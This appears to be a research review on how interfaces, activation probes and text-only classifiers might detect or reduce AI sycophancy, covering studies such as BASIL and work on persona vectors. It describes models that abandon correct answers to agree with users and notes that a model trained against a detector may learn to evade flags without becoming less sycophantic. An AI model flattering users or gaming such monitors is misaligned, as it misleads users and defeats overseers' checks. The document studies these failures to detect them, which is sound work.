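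The public summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises people to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This is sensible advice for getting a less sycophantic answer, but it doesn't help people recognise a sycophantic one. The experiments scored the models' answers and didn't test whether users could detect sycophancy. To detect it this way, a user would have to ask the question with and without their opinion in separate conversations and compare the answers.

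### What an interface could show

Few people will repeat their questions this patiently, but software could do it for them. The table lists four possible designs. Researchers have tested related designs for other purposes, but apparently no one has tested whether any of these four helps users detect sycophancy.

| Design | What it would reveal | Tested for sycophancy? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
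| Paired answers to opposite framings | Whether the verdict follows the user | Untested with users | At least twice as much to read |
| A second model that can't see the user's view | What the assistant says when it has nobody to please | On models only | Loses facts that come with the view |
| The user's own answer and reasons first | How far the assistant moved the user | Untested | Effort before any help arrives |
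| The strongest opposing case | What a one-sided answer left out | Untested | Can make settled matters look disputed |

An interface could automate Hana's check by showing paired answers. It would rewrite her story from Iris's side, run each version several times and report the results, for example that the assistant sided with Hana in all five runs of her version and with Iris in four of five runs of the other. This would work only if the rewrite kept the facts intact. Seeing replies in pairs may have helped the outside expert in Bo and colleagues' study, though the expert also knew the subject.

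The second design closely resembles the most effective treatment in Dubois and colleagues' study, in which the answering model never saw the original statement. How users would react to such a second opinion is less certain. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people received an AI model's recommendations along with second opinions that they were told came from other people or another AI. Second opinions generally made people less likely to follow bad recommendations, except when they came from a second AI that mostly agreed with the first.

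How often the opinions agreed mattered more than where they came from. This is encouraging for the use of a second model that can't see the user's view, because it should disagree more often when the first model is tailoring its answers to that view. The experiment didn't test this, since its AI wasn't adapting to anyone's beliefs.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason about a problem before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people followed wrong AI advice less often with such steps than with ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective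 versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Recent trials have had mixed results. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain-teasers. People without help got 33% of the answers right, and those who could open ChatGPT's explanations immediately got 49%. A third group answered first, then saw the puzzle again with the explanations available. They got 38% right on their own and 67% on the second attempt.

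The third group also opened about twice as many explanations, which may account for much of its advantage. The explanations were always correct, so someone who trusted them blindly would have done well too. The trial shows that answering first can make people use good advice more, but it doesn't show that answering first helps them reject bad advice.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group used a chatbot that offered only tutoring until they had stated a position and a supporting reason, after which it could also write text. This group spent longer on the essay and found it more effort than people using an ordinary chatbot. They then checked eight AI-written passages for errors faster and with similar accuracy, so the two tasks together took both groups about the same time.

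AI text made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% among people using the ordinary chatbot. But the share was just as low (25%) in a group whose chatbot was due to unlock on a timer, so asking for a reason may not have caused the reduction.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts, some containing planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if a step changed, and others did both. The assumption questions led to less over-reliance than the what-if questions, but neither was clearly better than no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reversed the ranking of the two kinds of questions. It also reversed the finding that people judged flawed drafts less accurately, so the researchers may have scored accuracy backwards in that analysis. People rated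 the combination of both exercises most helpful, though it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance.

None of these trials involved sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant that can read the user's reasons can tailor its agreement to them. The students in Bo and colleagues' study wrote down their guesses first and still made almost no progress with the sycophantic chatbot.

A safer interface would store the user's initial answer, reasons and confidence where the assistant can't see them, then show them to the user after the conversation. Users could then check how sure they had been, but recording an answer might also make them cling to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people used others' estimates better when they hadn't yet formed their own.

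### Showing the strongest opposing case

One-sided facts can change people's opinions without any flattery, so an interface might help users more by supplying the missing arguments than by removing praise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides some evidence for this. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after either hearing two AIs argue opposite sides or consulting a single AI adviser.

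| People's views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The debate clearly worked better than the other method for people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved with both, and the difference between the two methods could be chance (p = 0.2). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that weaker models acting as judges don't get this benefit, so a developer couldn't simply have one read the debate and tell the user who won.

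In these debates, each side had an AI committed to arguing for it. But a sycophantic assistant that has to argue against its own user may dodge the user's arguments, as Frantzi and colleagues' voice assistant often did. The opposing case should therefore come from a model that doesn't know which side the user is on. The interface should also show how strong the evidence is for each side, or users will learn to doubt honest answers as readily as sycophantic ones.

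## Can the model itself signal when it is bending toward the user?

A developer can check for sycophancy in ways that users can't. It can run a question again without the user's opinion, read the numbers the model computes while writing, or have a model judge the finished reply. Any of these checks could trigger a warning beside a particular answer, which would be more informative than a banner above every conversation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested such banners and found that they lowered people's trust without clearly changing their judgment.

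### Comparing answers with and without the opinion

Software could take the opinion out of a prompt, ask again and report whether the answer changed. Some ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* did something similar by rewording their questions by hand. But a changed answer isn't always sycophantic, because an opinion can be evidence. If a beekeeper of 20 years thinks a hive is diseased, an assistant should take the idea more seriously than if nobody had suggested it.

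Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate a justified change from an excessive one. They ask a model how likely a claim X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence, if it is consistent with its own numbers:

P*(X given E) = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

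The model also estimates this probability directly, in response to three prompts. One contains no opinion, one says that a named stranger believes X, and one says "I believe X". Atwell and colleagues compare the answers in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that a move from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The extra shift for the user is

ln(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − ln(p_stranger / (1 − p_stranger))

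Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit. It also estimates that 60% of tenants would have dated photographs of a clean flat if the landlord had to pay, and 20% if not. By Bayes' rule, learning that this tenant has such photographs should raise the model's estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

| Opinion in the prompt | Model's estimate | Log odds | Distance from 75% |
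|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.10 | 0 points |
| "Emma believes the landlord must pay" | 80% | 1.39 | 5 points |
| "I believe the landlord must pay" | 90% | 2.20 | 15 points |

The tenant's opinion moved the model by 1.10. A stranger's opinion would have moved it by 0.29, so the remaining 0.81 is the extra shift for the user, which BASIL counts as sycophantic.

Atwell and colleagues asked six fairly small models to predict how conversations would end, and to judge whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

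| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave extra weight to the user's opinion, but in GPT-4o-mini most of the change would have happened no matter whose opinion it was. Simply comparing its responses with and without the user's view would have greatly overstated how much it favored the user. Using a stranger's opinion as the comparison corrects for this only imperfectly, because quoting a single stranger may hint at what the user thinks.

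BASIL is better suited to comparing models over many questions than to flagging a single answer. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' estimates typically missed their own Bayesian answer by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by less than 6 points in every model, and in some it made the error smaller. The error can shrink when a model has reacted too weakly to the evidence and the user's opinion pushes its estimate in the right direction.

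### How much weight does the user's word deserve?

BASIL's comparison assumes that the user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's. But the tenant has lived in the flat and read the lease, and Emma may have done neither, so the tenant's opinion could deserve some extra weight. The 75% benchmark is even stricter because it leaves out everyone's opinion, so even the 5-point move toward Emma counts as an error.

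In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether deference to users has much to do with pleasing them. In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the conversation, which a good assistant often should do. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer.

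The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, as in BASIL, but they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than either. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only an independent grader would see their answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models give unsupported claims too much weight as evidence, and that seeking approval explains less of this behavior than people assume.

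The grader test may understate the models' tendency to please, because in both versions the prompt specified that only factual correctness would affect the score. The models also answered with a single letter, which left no room for tact or encouragement. The conclusion is therefore better supported for exam questions than for personal disputes.

The researchers also found that models that resist users tend to resist good information. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources.

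Shapira, Cheng and Orgad leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise, since this depends on the stakes and the assistant's purpose. Software can show that a user's opinion changed the answer, but someone still has to decide whether that change was appropriate.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and flags the reply if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using replies they have already labelled.

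One way to choose the probe's weights is to subtract the average activations for straight replies from the average for sycophantic ones. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose there were only two, averaging (3, 1) for sycophantic replies and (1, 2) for straight ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the direction that separates the two kinds of reply. A new reply with activations (3, 0) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6, and one with (1, 3) would score −1, so the probe would rate the first as more likely to be sycophantic.

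A persona vector is a direction of this kind for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers calculate it from the difference between a model's average activations when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a website that uses persona vectors to predict a chatbot's traits from its instructions before its designer deploys it. The designer could use this to see that the chatbot is likely to be sycophantic, but it wouldn't help a user identify which answers to doubt.

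Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used simple arithmetic problems and factual questions that the model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 is genuine.

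In the early layers of one Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical. By the middle layers they had separated, and a probe could tell sycophantic agreement from other replies with an AUROC above 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other one, so guessing would give 0.5. The direction for praise was distinct from both kinds of agreement throughout.

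The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations to test its effect. Across the layers of the Qwen model, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points, but changed genuine agreement and praise by only about 1 point. Two other models showed a similar pattern, though it was less clear in one of them.

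This is encouraging because the two kinds of agreement can look the same, and a probe could give users information they can't get by reading closely. But because praise has a separate direction, a flattery gauge could read zero while the assistant endorsed a false claim. A single "sycophancy" reading could therefore mislead people.

But the probe may be detecting falsehood more than deference. All the sycophantic replies endorsed errors and all the genuine agreements were true, and Vennemeyer and colleagues say that the relation to honesty and deception remains open. If the probe mainly detects false statements, it won't help with a reply about a quarrel that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out the other side.

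A probe can also be highly accurate without having learned anything about sycophancy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its probes on similar material, in which 29% of the straight replies agreed with a user who was right. A probe that flagged every agreement would catch all the sycophantic replies and wrongly flag 29% of the straight ones. With equal numbers of each kind, it would be right about 86% of the time.

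Probes can also fail when users apply pressure in a new way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad trained a probe on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. It was 99% accurate on new questions of the same type. When users objected after the model had answered, accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. Its AUROC was still 0.79, so it could rank replies fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On the scoring used for people, its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1, the same as Ben's, but its response bias made its classifications useless.

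Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe. For most commercial assistants that means the developer, who would also choose the threshold.

### Asking a model to judge or confess

Other detectors read only the finished text. Jiang and colleagues labelled replies from 17 models by whether the model had reversed its usual verdict to match the user's preference, then compared 14 of these detectors on them. The best was RoBERTa-large, a small language model they had trained on labelled examples. It averaged 70.1% on AUROC and classified 64.7% of replies correctly, compared with 50% on both for guessing. That AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.75, between Ana's and Ben's.

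Two general-purpose models, used as judges without training for the task, were correct 55.3% and 51.9% of the time. Both were small, so a leading model might do better.

Performance also varied widely depending on which model wrote the replies. RoBERTa-large reached 88.1% AUROC on replies from Mistral models but only 59.7% on those from Gemini models, and nearly every detector failed on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. A related detector averaged 66.7% on the model family it was trained on and 59.5% on other families. In a separate test, a detector trained on nine open models reached 79.5% on GPT models, so more varied training may help.

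The detectors had a harder task than an assistant's developer would, because they were given neither the user's message nor the model's usual verdict. A developer could get the usual verdict by asking the model a neutral question, as Jiang and colleagues did when labelling the replies, and would rarely need to guess from the wording alone. Text-only detectors would be more useful to outsiders, such as the makers of a browser extension, who can work without the developer's help.

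A user might also ask the assistant whether it was just being agreeable, but the answer could be sycophantic too, because the question suggests which answer the user expects. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found a comparable problem in models' reports about themselves. Models rated a task as less unpleasant when a tool's description implied that it would bring relief, though the task had not changed.

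Training might make admissions more reliable. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that a model trained to admit factual mistakes when asked also became much more likely to disclose hidden goals from its instructions. Sycophancy may be harder for a model to report, because it usually comes from training rather than instructions. Researchers would also have to count false confessions, because an assistant that always admitted to flattery would be no more informative than Dev, the imaginary user who flagged everything.

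### When most flags are wrong

Like Ben's flags, a good detector's flags are often wrong when few answers are sycophantic. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are sycophantic, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct.

This hypothetical detector has a d′ of about 2.1, far above the text-only detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested. If their best one caught 65% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 35% of non-sycophantic ones, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Those detection and false-alarm rates roughly match its accuracy.

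The table shows how the results change with the rate of sycophancy, for the detector that catches 80% with 10% false alarms.

| Answers that are sycophantic | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 25% | 73% | 7% |
| 38% | 83% | 12% |

The last two rows use the rates of sycophancy that Anthropic measured with a classifier in conversations about relationships and spirituality. A developer could therefore make flags more trustworthy by showing them only on subjects where its model is often sycophantic. But the lack of a flag would be less reassuring on those subjects.

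Where sycophancy is rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a detector's flags more than catching more cases does. Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic. If a detector caught all of them but also flagged 10% of the other answers, 53% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 80% of them but flagged just 2% of the others, 82% would be correct.

### What would users do with a flag?

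A user who rejected every flagged answer would discard 90 non-sycophantic answers to avoid 80 sycophantic ones. It would make more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check further, for example by retelling the story from the other side.

The tenant who was 70% sure about the deposit should become 87% sure if an assistant with a 10% chance of being sycophantic agrees. If the detector flags the answer, the tenant should be 78% sure, and if it doesn't, about 90%. So a flag should make the tenant more cautious, but the assistant's agreement still counts as some evidence. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag honest agreement than honest disagreement. If it often mistakes honest agreement for sycophancy, a flag should lower the tenant's confidence by less.

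Few people will do this calculation. They may ignore the flags after a few obvious mistakes, or trust an answer because it wasn't flagged. They may also be more likely to dismiss a flag when they like the answer, because people look much harder for faults in unwelcome evidence.

No published trial seems to have shown people warnings that a particular answer was sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues want their detectors to alert users but tested them only against labelled replies. The nearest evidence is Smith and colleagues' experiment, in which warnings about particular messages greatly reduced a manipulative chatbot's influence. But people could heed those warnings without giving up a flattering view of their own conduct.

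A trial could give one group flags from a real detector and another group the same number of flags placed at random. The detector's flags would improve detection if they helped people tell sycophantic answers from straight ones. If both groups just became more suspicious of sycophantic and straight answers alike, the flags would have changed only their response bias. Researchers would also need to ask people how sure they were of their own views to measure influence.

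### Flagging it or fixing it

Making the model less sycophantic would help even people who ignore warnings, but developers first have to find what causes the sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that training one small open model to imitate example replies raised the share of its answers to open-ended questions that validated the user from 19% to 81%. After training on preferences, the share was 76%. Correcting only the preference data would have left most of the problem in that model.

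Some fixes also make the model worse in other ways. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told a small Llama model to consider whether users' claims were correct before agreeing. The rate at which it gave in to users fell from 57% to 22%, and its feedback on people's work became less flattering, but its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 57% to 36%. The researchers also tried setting 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero, choosing weights that supported sycophancy. This reduced the rate of giving in to 38% and left general abilities largely intact, but it had mixed effects on feedback and made the model less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Neither method consistently reduced social sycophancy.

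Atwell and colleagues instead trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its own estimates. In their main test, one version of this training cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model therefore treated the two more equally but was still influenced by both.

Developers can also use directions in a model's activations to change its replies as it writes them. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models toward critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. This achieved 68% and 98% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a method designed for that purpose. The steered models made no new errors on 16 facts, which is too few to show that their other abilities were unharmed.

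A developer with a good detector might use it in training instead of showing its results to users. But training against the detector can make it less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without becoming less sycophantic.

Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid visible flags. Each flag would make the product look untrustworthy, and many would be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to eliminate sycophancy because it keeps users engaged, though the study they cite for this is about social media. Obvious sycophancy can harm a company, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update, but subtler sycophancy that users don't notice carries less of this risk. A developer who controls the threshold for flagging can also make flags as rare as it likes.

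When a user's opinion alone has clearly made the model abandon a correct answer, the developer can simply show the answer the model would have given without that opinion, and no flag is needed. A visible signal is more useful when it's unclear whether the answer should have changed. For example, the interface could report that the assistant advised against opening a café until the user said they were set on it. The user would then know whether they had given the assistant a good reason to change its advice or had only told it what they wanted.
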